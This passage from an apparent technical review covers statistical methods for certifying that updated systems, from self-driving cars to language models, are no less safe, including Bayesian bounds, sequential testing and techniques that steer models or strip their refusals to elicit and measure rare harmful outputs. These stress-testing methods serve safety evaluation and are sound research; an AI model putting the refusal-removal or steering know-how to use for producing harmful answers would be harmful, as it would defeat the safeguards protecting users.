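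Under IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, past operation counts only if the system and its conditions of use are unchanged, so any update resets the record to zero. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, consider this rule too strict. They accept that a small change can ruin a system's reliability but say this is rare.

### The worst prior that fits what the developer believes

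Ordinary Bayesian inference needs a complete prior, and few developers can defend one. Conservative Bayesian inference starts from a few beliefs that the developer can defend, then uses whichever prior fitting those beliefs gives the least favourable answer.

In the simplest case, the developer wants to show that the failure rate is at most $p_0$. Before the test, they are confident with probability $\theta$ that the rate is at most $\varepsilon$, a much lower rate that the engineers were aiming for. (Here $\varepsilon$ is a goal, not a tolerance.) They have no other beliefs about the rate. The worst prior puts the whole probability $\theta$ exactly at $\varepsilon$, because a clean run is less likely there than at any lower rate and so does the least to confirm it. It puts the remaining $1-\theta$ just above $p_0$, where the claim is false but a clean run is as likely as it can be. After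 $n$ clean, independent trials, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the claim is true:

$$C = \frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p_0)^n}.$$

Setting $C$ to the required confidence $c$ and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{\ln\left[\dfrac{c\,(1-\theta)}{(1-c)\,\theta}\right]}{\ln\left[(1-\varepsilon)/(1-p_0)\right]} \approx \frac{1}{p_0-\varepsilon}\,\ln\left[\frac{c\,(1-\theta)}{(1-c)\,\theta}\right].$$

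Salako and colleagues consider a self-driving car that must cause no more than $10^{-8}$ deaths per mile, roughly the rate for human drivers in the United States. If the developer starts out 90% confident that the car meets a stricter goal of $10^{-10}$, the car must drive 75.5 million miles without a death to give 95% confidence that it meets the $10^{-8}$ limit. The zero-failure test, which uses no prior, requires about 300 million miles.

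Most of that saving comes from the prior. The 75.5 million miles only raise the developer's confidence that the car meets the bound from 90% to 95%. A developer who starts at 50% needs 297 million miles, one who starts at 10% needs 519 million, and one who starts at 95% needs none. A car whose true rate is just above the bound would get through 75.5 million miles without a death 47% of the time. The method therefore lets the developer run a weaker test because they already think such a car unlikely, and the floor on black-box tests still applies.

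Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, extended the method to records that contain failures. By their theorem, one death in the example raises the requirement from 75.5 million miles to about 1.7 billion. The exact bound without a prior requires 474 million miles with one death. The theorem requires more because, after a failure, the worst prior moves the favourable 90% from $\varepsilon$ to $10^{-15}$, the lowest rate the developer considers possible. A car that good would almost never have a fatal accident, so the death is strong evidence that the car is not that good.

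After a failure, a developer usually fixes the fault and starts a new test, ignoring the earlier trials. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and David Wright that it is more cautious to keep the whole record, including the failure, and assume that the fix changed nothing.

Salako and Muhammad also show how much a smooth prior can add to confidence without anyone noticing. With a uniform prior, 4,602 clean trials give 99% confidence that the next 46 will be clean too. If the developer keeps only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of failure rates, and assumes the worst within each range, the requirement rises to between 39,000 and 47,000 clean trials. Few developers could justify the rest of the uniform prior's shape, yet it reduces the required testing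 by about nine tenths.

### Reasons to believe that a change did no harm

For an update, the developer has to consider two unknown failure rates, the incumbent's and the candidate's. Salako and colleagues link them through "confidence in improvement", the probability $\varphi$ that the candidate's rate is no higher than the incumbent's. An exactly equal candidate counts as an improvement under this definition. They list several grounds for such confidence, each with its own source of doubt:

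| Change | Reason to expect no harm | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers rebuild the system with better methods | Systems built with these methods usually fail less | The new system may be unusually poor for its kind, or the old one unusually good |
| Engineers fix known defects | The failures those defects caused will stop | Fixes sometimes introduce new faults |
| Engineers add an independent safety monitor | The new system fails only on inputs where the old one also failed | The monitor may cause failures of its own |
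| The system moves from a harsh test to easier real use | Difficult inputs are less frequent in real use | The testers may have misjudged which inputs are difficult |

For example, suppose a car has 10 accidents per million miles in rain and 1 in dry weather. If 30% of its test miles but only 10% of its customers' miles are in rain, it has 3.7 accidents per million miles in the test and 1.9 in real use. The argument works even if nobody knows the two accident rates, as long as rain is the more dangerous condition and both rates stay the same.

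$\varphi$ should come from history, such as how often similar fixes have made similar systems worse, but in practice it is often a judgement. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider an unchanged car that moves from winter to summer driving. Difficult situations make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, and on that basis they set $\varphi$ at 90%. In their example, 1,000 clean winter trials replace only about 120 summer ones. They do not give a method for deriving $\varphi$ from the two percentages or cover software updates, and leave both to future work.

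### How much of the old record carries over

In the main example of Salako and colleagues, the developer is 90% confident that each version meets the goal of $10^{-10}$, and 95% confident that the candidate is no worse than the incumbent. The worst prior that fits these beliefs has four possibilities:

| Incumbent's failure rate | Candidate's failure rate | Prior probability |
|---|---|---|
| At the goal | At the goal | 85% |
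| Just above the bound | Just above the bound | 5% |
| Almost zero | Just above the bound | 5% |
| Fails every time | At the goal | 5% |

After $m$ clean miles by the incumbent and $n$ by the candidate, the confidence that the candidate meets the bound is

$$C = \frac{(\varphi+\theta-1)(1-\varepsilon)^{m+n}}{(\varphi+\theta-1)(1-\varepsilon)^{m+n} + (\varphi-\theta)(1-p_0)^{m+n} + (1-\varphi)(1-p_l)^m(1-p_0)^n},$$

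where $p_l$ is the lowest possible failure rate, here $10^{-15}$. This formula gives the number of clean miles the candidate needs for 95% confidence:

| Incumbent's clean miles | Clean miles the candidate needs |
|---|---|
| Incumbent ignored | 75.5 million |
| 1 | 81 million |
| 75.5 million | 51 million |
| 460 million | 17 million |
| 1 billion | 21 million |
| 10 billion | 112 million |
| 100 billion | 1.02 billion |

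A very short record slightly lowers confidence in the candidate, from 90% to 89.5%, because the first clean mile rules out an incumbent that fails every time, and the worst prior paired that incumbent with a good candidate. As the record grows, it becomes unlikely that both versions are just above the bound, and the incumbent's miles start to help. They help most at about 460 million miles, or between 460 and 530 million across the forms of confidence in improvement that the paper compares.

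Even the best case depends heavily on the developer's beliefs, because a candidate just above the bound would still complete 17 million miles without a death 84% of the time.

Beyond that point, more clean miles by the incumbent count against the candidate. An incumbent exactly at the goal would average one death per 10 billion miles, so it has only a 37% chance of driving that far without one. After 100 billion clean miles, the incumbent must be far better than its goal. The only possibility in the prior that still fits the record is an almost perfect incumbent and a candidate just above the bound. From then on, the candidate needs roughly one more clean mile for every 99 the incumbent adds, without limit.

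Salako and colleagues expect readers to object that nobody believes an excellent incumbent makes a bad successor likely. But the developer has stated nothing that rules this out. The 5% doubt about the change is an overall figure, so the worst prior can assign all of it to the case where the incumbent is almost perfect.

A self-driving fleet would take a long time to reach 10 billion miles, but an assistant handles requests much faster. With a bound of 1 in 10,000 and a goal of 1 in a million, all the numbers in the table shrink by a factor of 10,000. The incumbent's record then helps most at 46,000 clean requests. After 10 million, the candidate needs about 102,000 clean trials, compared with 7,550 if the developer ignores the incumbent. A popular assistant could reach 10 million clean requests quickly in any area where it almost never fails.

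The result also depends on what the developer believes about the candidate. Zhao and colleagues studied a developer who is 90% confident that the incumbent meets its goal but has no such belief about the candidate. If the bound is the RAND figure for human drivers, the incumbent must drive 69 million clean miles. The candidate must then drive another 19 million if $\varphi$ is 99%, or about 170 million if $\varphi$ is 80%. Only a developer who is certain that the change did no harm can add the two records together.

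### The belief that stops the growth

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, identify a further belief, unconditional improvement, that removes the problem. The developer must believe with probability $\varphi$ that the candidate is no worse than the incumbent, whatever the incumbent's true failure rate. The worst prior then cannot concentrate the doubt on cases where the incumbent's failure rate is very low.

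An added safety monitor can justify this belief, because it should remove failures from a good system as well as a bad one. Better development methods can't justify it, because they make new systems better than old ones only on average, and an old system that turned out exceptionally well will probably be better than its replacement.

Under unconditional improvement, more clean miles by the incumbent always raise confidence in the candidate. As the incumbent's record grows, that confidence approaches

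$$\frac{\varphi(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\varphi(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\varphi)(1-p_0)^n},$$

which is the formula for a single system with $\varphi$ in place of $\theta$. With $\varphi$ at 95%, a long enough record brings confidence in an untested candidate as close to 95% as the developer likes. With $\varphi$ at 90%, the candidate still needs about 75.5 million miles of its own, the same as if the incumbent had never existed. An unlimited record can therefore never make an untested candidate more trustworthy than the argument that the change was harmless.

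The theorem covers only this limit, and the researchers left the full solution for shorter records to later work. *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini, 2024) studies the case where the developer has some confidence that the system contains no faults. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) uses the same kind of inference to expand a new system's use in steps.

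### When the new version is certainly no worse

Suppose a developer is certain that the candidate is no worse than the incumbent, and uses what they know about the incumbent's failure rate as the prior for the candidate. Littlewood and colleagues proved that this prior is too optimistic, even though it seems cautious.

To see why, suppose the incumbent is equally likely to fail once in 1,000 trials or once in 100,000, and the candidate then passes 5,000 trials without a failure. If the candidate has the same two possible rates, the test almost rules out the higher one, which would produce no failures only 0.7% of the time. The expected failure rate falls to about 1 in 59,000. But a candidate that replaces a poor incumbent might fail once in 5,000 trials, a fifth as often as the incumbent, and would then have a 37% chance of passing the test. If this rate replaces 1 in 1,000 as the higher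 possibility, the expected rate after the same test is about 1 in 16,000, because the test is less likely to detect a moderate improvement on a bad system than the bad system itself.

The same paper shows that a modest belief about the incumbent limits how much testing can show about the candidate. Suppose the developer is 99% sure that the incumbent fails less than once in 1,000 trials, and 90% sure that the candidate is no worse. After the candidate completes 1,000 trials without a failure, its worst-case expected failure rate is 1.04 in 1,000. After 10,000 it is 1 in 1,000, and it never goes lower, because the developer has stated no belief that either version might be better than that. If the developer also believes there is a 50% chance that the incumbent has no faults, 10,000 trials without a failure lower the rate to about 1 in 27,000. That belief is reasonable for a simple shutdown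 system in a nuclear plant, but hard to defend for a language model.

### Whether retrained models fit

All these calculations start from the developer's belief, held before the test, that the candidate is no worse, and they produce a cap on its failure rate. A developer who used them to show no regression would be assuming much of the conclusion. Under unconditional improvement, clean trials of the incumbent leave the probability that the candidate is no worse at exactly $\varphi$. The approach can still support a no-regression claim if the cap is no higher than the tolerance.

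The value of $\varphi$ therefore needs good evidence. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* says that any software update can undermine predictions based on past driving, while Salako and colleagues think that small changes rarely cause serious harm. Neither gives a frequency for AI updates. In the essay-grading study, two of five model updates clearly reduced agreement between graders. Five updates are too few for a reliable estimate, and agreement is not a failure rate, but if harmful updates were about as frequent elsewhere, $\varphi$ would be around 60%. In Salako and colleagues' model, the incumbent's record is useless if $\varphi$ is below $\theta$. With $\theta$ at 90%, the candidate would need at least 87 million clean miles, more than if the developer ignored the incumbent.

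A better history could support a higher figure. Someone who starts with no opinion needs to see 18 harmless updates in a row to give the next one a 95% chance of being harmless, and 98 in a row for 99%. But the developer also has to know that those updates were harmless. If the failures that matter happen once in 100 million miles, the history can show only that no update did obvious damage, because nobody could have measured whether each one made those failures slightly more common.

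The strongest argument for unconditional improvement is that the candidate fails only where the incumbent failed. Retraining also undermines this argument, because almost every retrained model has some negative flips, which are errors on inputs the incumbent got right. The argument works better when an engineer leaves the model unchanged and adds a filter that can only block answers. Even then, it shows only that the update adds no harmful answers, because the filter may also block harmless ones. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues make a similar distinction for cars, where a change meant to improve performance may not improve safety.

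Confidence in improvement is even harder to justify for every slice. Better performance in mathematics is no reason to expect better answers about medicines in Swahili. If retraining shifts the failure rate on those questions slightly up or down at random, the probability that it is no higher than before is about 50%. Confidence would be easier to defend with a tolerance, but in the published models the candidate must be no worse at all.

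Doubts also add up across slices. Starting from 90% confidence that a slice meets a goal of 1 failure in a million, 7,550 clean trials give 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. If the remaining doubts about 50 slices are independent, the probability that all 50 are below that bound is 8%. The intersection-union argument doesn't help here, because it limits how often a bad candidate passes, not the probability that the claim is false. To keep the total doubt within 5% however the slices are related, the developer needs 99.9% confidence in each, which takes about 47,600 clean trials per slice. That is more than the 29,956 that the zero-failure test needs without any prior.

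Finally, the two-version results assume that the previous version has had no failures. Salako and colleagues chose this case because engineers usually fix and reassess a critical system after any failure. An assistant that gives a seriously wrong answer once in 1,000 requests doesn't have a failure-free record, and its logs may not show which answers were wrong. The logs also need to show what kind of failure occurred. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied software that decides whether a car should intervene. They found that records that don't distinguish missed dangers from false alarms can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

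## The view that rare failures should be made frequent and then scaled back

The approaches so far all rely on failures happening at their natural rate. But the developer of a language model can also change how it picks its words. Supporters of amplification use this to make a rare failure common, count how often it happens, and calculate from that how often the unaltered model fails. The floor on black-box testing doesn't apply to trials of the altered model.

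Models that look safe often have failures of this kind. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it chose words with normal randomness and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Testing one model this way takes over three million answers. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem on benchmarks where models are nearly perfect.

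### Weighting each failure

The standard way to calculate back is importance sampling. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the normal model gives answer $x$, and $q(x)$ the probability that the altered model gives it. Let $h(x)$ be 1 if the answer is a failure and 0 if not. The normal model's failure rate is

$$\sum_x p(x)\,h(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,h(x).$$

The right-hand side is an average over answers from the altered model, so the developer can draw $n$ answers from that model and estimate the rate as

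$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i).$$

Each failure's weight is its probability under normal sampling divided by its probability with the alteration. Both are products of the model's probabilities for each successive token (a word or part of a word).

For example, an assistant might sometimes give one of two wrong answers to a question about a medicine. Normally it gives the first 8 times in 100,000 and the second 2 times in 100,000, so its failure rate is 1 in 10,000. The altered version gives each of them 10% of the time. The first answer then has weight 0.0008 and the second 0.0002. A batch of 1,000 answers contains about 100 of each, so the estimate is about $(100 \times 0.0008 + 100 \times 0.0002)/1{,}000$, or 1 in 10,000. Its standard error is about 8% of the rate. Ordinary sampling would need about 1.7 million answers to be that precise.

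The ideal altered model would produce only failures, in the same proportions as the normal model does. Nobody can sample from it directly, so Angell and colleagues approximate it by steering. They average the model's internal activations over harmful examples and over safe ones, subtract the safe average from the harmful one, and add the result to the model's activations while it writes. If the steering is too strong, the model writes failures that the normal model would hardly ever write, which get almost no weight in the estimate. To prevent this, they mix some of the normal model's word probabilities back in, or switch to the normal model after the first few words. They choose the settings with an automatic search on a tenth of the requests.

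Their estimates matched direct counts while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to measure rates of around 1 in 10,000. This reduction is much smaller than in the medicine example, partly because real harmful answers come in many wordings with very different statistical weights. The method also requires a reliable grader and access to the model's weights.

Each estimate applies to one request, and small changes in wording can change it greatly. Angell and colleagues estimate that the model Phi-4 gives a harmful answer about 5 times in a trillion when someone asks how to make a person feel inferior because of their gender. One of 25 ordinary rewordings raised the estimate to 1.5 in 1,000. A slice's failure rate is an average over all the requests in it, so precise measurements on a few requests may miss most of the risk. If one request in 100 fails 1% of the time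 and the rest never fail, the slice's failure rate is 1 in 10,000, but a test of 50 requests has a 61% chance of including none of the requests that can fail.

### Following the failure rate back along a line

Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, extrapolate instead of reweighting. They blended the next-token scores of Qwen 3 4B, in varying proportions, with those of a copy whose tendency to refuse had been removed. They measured how often several blends complied with a harmful request, fitted a straight line to the logarithm of that rate, and extended the line to the original model. They found the straight-line relationship empirically and warn that it may not hold elsewhere.

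They tested whether the method could identify, among requests the model had refused 100 times out of 100, those it would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. The method did as well as plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer answers, and it did better than importance sampling. However, the importance sampling here drew directly from the copy that doesn't refuse, without the refinements that Angell and colleagues use. The test also measures only whether the estimates put requests in the right order, so overestimating every rate tenfold wouldn't change the score.

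Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, get the line from a single batch of graded answers. ALE requires two versions of a model, before and after an update, that use the same tokens, and the full probabilities that both assign to every possible next token. It combines them as

$$\log p_\alpha = \log p_M + \alpha\,(\log p_M - \log p_N) - \log Z_\alpha ,$$

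where $M$ is the earlier version, $N$ is the later one, and $Z_\alpha$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Setting $\alpha$ to $-1$ gives $N$ and setting it to 0 gives $M$. Values above 0 go past $M$ in the opposite direction to the update. For example, if the update cut the odds of an unsafe token from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, each further step multiplies the odds by ten, so at $\alpha = 2$ they are 1 in 10.

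To choose $\alpha$, ALE draws ungraded answers at many settings and measures how far each setting has moved the model from $M$. It uses these measurements to estimate the shape of the failure curve and picks the strongest setting at which the curve still looks straight. It then draws and grades 1,024 answers at that setting. In the main example, the model must write code that compares two secret tokens, and it fails if it uses an ordinary equality test, whose running time can leak information. The chosen setting was $\alpha = 4.5$, where 124 of the 1,024 answers failed.

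The same answers also give the slope of the line. The failure rate $P(\alpha)$ is the sum of the probabilities of all failing answers $y$, so

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\log P(\alpha) = \sum_{y\ \text{fails}} \frac{p_\alpha(y)}{P(\alpha)}\;\frac{d}{d\alpha}\log p_\alpha(y).$$

The fraction is the share of failures that take the form $y$. The slope is therefore the average, over failures, of how fast each one's log-probability grows with $\alpha$, and the token probabilities are enough to calculate that. If $m$ of $n$ answers fail at the chosen setting $\alpha^*$ and the average is $\hat s$, the estimated rate at any other setting $\beta$ is

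$$\hat P(\beta) = \frac{m}{n}\,e^{(\beta-\alpha^*)\hat s}.$$

With 124 failures and a slope of, say, 1.7, this gives about 1 in 17,000 for $M$ and 1 in 95,000 for $N$. Because the extrapolation is long, an error of just 0.2 in the slope would make the estimate for $N$ wrong by a factor of three.

Reichherzer and colleagues tested ALE on versions of the model Qwen3-8B that they had trained to write safer code. They compared 41 estimates with direct counts, for failure rates from about 3% down to a few in 100,000, and 37 of the estimates were within a factor of three of the counted rate. Some of the disagreement comes from the direct counts, a few of which rest on only five failures. A count of five is consistent with a true rate from a third of the measured rate to 2.3 times that rate.

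They also compared ALE with importance sampling, both on ALE's own graded answers and with a separate graded pilot to choose the setting, as Angell and colleagues do. The typical error below is the factor by which the median estimate differs from the direct count, and the scatter is how widely the estimates vary.

| Method | Typical error, short expressions | Graded answers | Typical error, whole functions | Scatter, whole functions | Graded answers |
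|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE extrapolation | 1.36 | 14,300 | 1.39 | 2.4 | 7,200 |
| Importance sampling on ALE's answers | 1.35 | 14,300 | 1.30 | 6.3 | 7,200 |
| Importance sampling with a graded pilot | 1.19 | 56,100 | 1.42 | 4.1 | 20,700 |

On 32 of the targets, ALE had a typical error of 1.35, while a line fitted to four settings, in the style of Pernice and Aranguri, had a typical error of 2.11 with the same number of graded answers. ALE mainly reduces the amount of grading. Counting ungraded answers too, it needed 50,200 answers for the short expressions, nearly as many as importance sampling with a pilot.

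### Extrapolating from the riskiest inputs

Earlier work dealt with rare inputs rather than rare answers to a given input. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure how likely each test request is to produce a bad answer, even if it never did so in the test. They then use the ten riskiest requests to forecast the riskiest one in a much larger set. If $Q(n)$ is the risk that only one request in $n$ exceeds, their model is

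$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-c},$$

with $C$ and $c$ fitted to those ten requests. For example, if $Q$ is 1 in 10,000 for $n = 10$ and 1 in 1,000 for $n = 100$, the left-hand side shrinks by a quarter with each tenfold increase in $n$. The forecast is then 0.6% for $n = 1{,}000$ and 5% for $n = 100{,}000$.

Jones and colleagues used 900 requests about dangerous substances to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of test size and forecast size, 72% were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 powers of ten), so some forecasts missed by far more than a factor of ten. About a third were too low, which is the more dangerous mistake. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because estimating the probability of any harmful answer took too much computation.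 Angell and colleagues propose their method as a way to remove this limitation.

These forecasts assume that real requests come from the same distribution as test requests. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that the forecasts can be wrong if real use includes a rare kind of request that the test lacks. The paper proposes training models so that their highest risks become easier to forecast.

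Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimated how often a random input makes a particular token the top-ranked output of a very small model. They used about 4 billion samples to establish the true probabilities, which lay between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each estimation method was limited to about 65,000 runs of the model. Two of the methods used importance sampling to favour inputs likely to trigger the token. Another split the model's internal activations into two parts and recombined them as if they were independent, which turned 65,000 samples into about 4 billion artificial ones.

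Importance sampling was the most accurate method. On the largest model, which had four layers, its better version had a root-mean-square error equivalent to a factor of about 5, compared with about 9 for the recombination method and 14 for guessing the same probability for every token. These figures make the methods look more accurate than they are, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities.

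Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would know those probabilities in a real test. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often finds no input that triggers the rarest tokens, so it returns an estimate of zero. The recombination method tends to overestimate because the two parts of the activations aren't independent. Parulekar and Liu instead split a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, nine successive steps that each have a 1 in 10 chance make up an event with a 1 in a billion chance. Their method was often the most accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates count as much worse, as they would in a release decision, the recombination method could do better.

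### What a failed attack is worth

Human testers make failures frequent too, by searching for prompts that break the model. A high success rate sounds like the mark of a good procedure, but Kaur shows that it says little about how much a clean result is worth. Suppose a testing campaign triggers a failure with probability $q_1$ if the model is unsafe and $q_0$ if it is acceptably safe. A campaign that finds nothing is then worth

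$$\kappa = \left|\log_2\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right|$$

bits of evidence for safety, where each bit halves the odds that the model is unsafe.

In Kaur's illustration, a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, so a failed campaign provides 3.17 bits of evidence that the model is safe. That divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine, as would about 4,400 clean prompts when the harm rate is 1 in 1,000. If the campaign succeeds against 85% of safe models instead of 10%, its failure provides only 0.58 bits, and even five such failures (2.92 bits) provide less evidence than one failure of the better campaign. If both rates are 90%, a failed campaign provides no evidence. A campaign of 100 prompts, each adapted to the last answer, counts as one trial because the prompts aren't independent.

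Amplification needs the same gap. If steering makes every model fail 90% of the time, the raw number of failures can't distinguish a safe model from an unsafe one. Testers have to use the weights or the slope. Kaur also wants testers to measure $q_1$ on a model known to have the fault. For an update, a developer could make a copy of the incumbent worse by slightly more than the tolerance, then run the campaign against both the copy and the original. If the tolerance is small, the two success rates would probably be very close, so a failed campaign against the candidate would provide little evidence that it had not regressed.

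### Failures that the altered model doesn't produce

The main objection to amplification is that the altered model may fail in different ways from the normal one. A reader's comment on Pernice and Aranguri's post gives an example. The normal model calls a user a numbskull once in a million conversations and a buffoon once in 100,000. The altered model often says "numbskull" but almost never "buffoon". Extrapolating from the altered model then gives an insult rate of 1 in a million, but the true rate is eleven times as high.

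Importance sampling is correct on average even in this case, but that doesn't help much in a single test. If the altered model says "buffoon" as rarely as the normal one, 99% of batches of 1,000 answers will not contain the word, and the estimate will be eleven times too low. The other 1% will usually contain it once, with a weight of 1, and the estimate will be about 90 times too high. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that the alteration leaves at its normal rate $p$, the developer needs about $3/p$ answers, the same minimum as in passive testing.

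This happened in one of Reichherzer and colleagues' tasks, a program that converts files for a web service. They had trained the model to use a safe function to load the files, so reversing the training brought back the unsafe one. But in two later versions, all the remaining failures came from mishandling an error that the safe function raised. In the version that failed 8 times in 100,000, ALE's extrapolated estimate was eight times too low, and the estimate from importance sampling was 24 times too low. The 95% interval around the extrapolated estimate also lay entirely below the direct count. Such intervals can't account for kinds of failure that are missing from the batch.

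All these methods also measure one specified failure at a time. Grading answers for insecure code provides no information about bad medical advice, and the calculations leave out inputs that nobody thought to test. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* adds that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even in a test.

*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) provides a guarantee, but for a different quantity. For each new prompt, its method predicts a lower bound on how many answers the model can give before its first unsafe one. The developer can require the bound to hold for about 90% of prompts, provided that new prompts come from the same distribution as those used for calibration. The guarantee doesn't limit how often the model fails on the remaining 10%, so it can't cap a slice's average failure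 rate.

### A factor of three in a comparison of two versions

An estimate within a factor of three is a good result for a rate that would otherwise take hundreds of thousands of answers to measure, but it is much less useful for comparing two versions. Suppose the incumbent fails once in 10,000 requests and the tolerance allows the candidate to fail twice in 10,000. If the estimate for the incumbent is three times too high and the estimate for the candidate is three times too low, a candidate that fails 9 times in 10,000 looks as good as the incumbent. To be sure that the candidate is within the tolerance, the developer would have to require its estimated rate to be at least 4.5 times lower than the incumbent's.

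Most of ALE's errors are smaller than that, but a test would still have low power. Suppose the two versions' errors are independent, roughly normal on a log scale, and as scattered as ALE's were on short expressions. A test that limits false certification to 5% would then pass an equally good candidate on one slice about 21% of the time. If the errors were as scattered as ALE's were on whole functions, it would pass 14% of the time.

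Some errors cancel if both estimates come from the same batch, but an error in the slope doesn't. In one of the coding tasks, further training cut the failure rate by a factor of about 33, while ALE's estimates implied a factor of about 125. The extrapolation also can't show that an update made things worse. It estimates that $M$ fails $e^{\hat s}$ times as often as $N$, but only when $\hat s$ is positive, so the later version always appears safer. A developer could reverse the path, but would then have to assume beforehand that the update did harm. Importance sampling on the same answers doesn't have this restriction. ALE may not work on slices that an update barely affects, because the difference between the two versions may not point towards the failure.

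Amplification is more promising for showing that the candidate's failure rate is below the tolerance, which makes a comparison with the incumbent unnecessary. Grading one batch of 1,024 answers for each of the assistant's 50 slices means grading about 51,000 answers. Without amplification, showing that every slice's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take 1.5 million trials with no failures. If the estimate for a slice is 1 in 100,000, the true rate is still well below 1 in 10,000 even if the estimate is off by a factor of three. But 4 of the 41 estimates were off by more than that, which would correspond to about five of the 50 slices, and the worst underestimate was off by a factor of eight. A developer could therefore require every estimate to be at most a tenth of the tolerance. That margin may be too small for a slice such as medical questions in Swahili, because the evidence for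 it comes from one model writing short pieces of code in answer to fixed prompts.

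## The view that certification should continue through release

A service that handles 10 million conversations a day can supply 1.5 million trials in under four hours. If the assistant's 50 areas have equal traffic, that is enough to certify a bound of 1 in 10,000 in each. These trials also use the unaltered model and real requests. Supporters of staged release would therefore give the candidate to a small share of users first, test it as the data arrive, and widen its use only while the results are good.

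Internet companies already release software this way. In *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019), Zhao, Liu and Deb describe the system at the ride-hailing company Uber. In their example, a new feature goes to 1% of users on the first day, then to 5%, 20%, 50% and 100%. Until the last day, an equally large control group keeps the old version, and an algorithm compares the two groups on measures such as app crashes and completed orders. If the feature makes one of these measures worse, the developers can switch it off. In *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022), Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian describe a similar practice at Netflix. They argue that no company can fully copy its live environment in a laboratory, so some faults will appear only in use.

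At the 1% stage, the 1.5 million trials take 15 days instead of four hours. Developers will want to look at the results before the trials finish, and ordinary tests don't account for that.

### Why repeated looks inflate the error

Suppose a candidate's failure rate is exactly 1 in 1,000 requests, the lowest rate the developer must not certify. The developer first applies a test that allows no failures in 2,995 trials. If the candidate fails that test, the developer might continue to 4,740 trials and allow one failure, then to 6,300 and allow two. The candidate has a 5% chance of passing each test taken alone, but a 9.4% chance of passing at least one of the three. That chance approaches 100% if the developer keeps extending the test in this way.

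Lindon and colleagues simulated the opposite mistake, a false alarm about a harmless update. They compared two identical streams of data after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 pairs, using two standard tests at the 5% level. One test raised a false alarm in 64 of 100 simulations, and the other in 57. Netflix developers had been repeating such tests during releases to catch faults early. Scientists also test repeatedly as they collect data. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of over 2,000 psychologists, 56% of whom admitted checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data.

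### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald solved this problem in the 1940s with the sequential probability ratio test, which he developed for quality control in factories. The tester picks two failure rates, a bad one $p_0$ and a good one $p_1$, and after every trial calculates how much more likely the results so far are under the good rate. After $n$ trials with $k$ failures, this likelihood ratio is

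$$L = \left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^{n-k}\left(\frac{p_1}{p_0}\right)^{k}.$$

If the tester accepts a 5% chance of passing a bad system and a 5% chance of rejecting a good one, they certify the system when $L$ reaches $0.95/0.05 = 19$, reject it when $L$ falls to 1/19, and continue testing while $L$ is between those limits.

For a bad rate of 1 in 1,000 and a good rate of 1 in 10,000, each clean trial multiplies $L$ by about 1.0009, and each failure divides it by 10. A candidate with no failures passes after about 3,270 trials. Each failure adds about 2,560 clean trials to that requirement, since it takes that many to multiply $L$ by 10. The test rejects the candidate if a second failure comes within about 1,850 trials, or a third within about 4,400.

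The table compares this with a fixed test that runs 6,300 trials and allows two failures.

| Candidate's true failure rate | Chance of passing Wald's test | Average trials in Wald's test | Chance of passing the fixed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 98% | 4,200 | 97% |
| 1 in 2,500 | 54% | 5,300 | 54% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 2,500 | 5% |

The two tests are almost equally strict, but Wald's needs about a third fewer trials on average for the good candidate and 60% fewer for the bad one. A fixed test can also stop early on a bad candidate, at the third failure, which lowers its average to about 2,900 trials.

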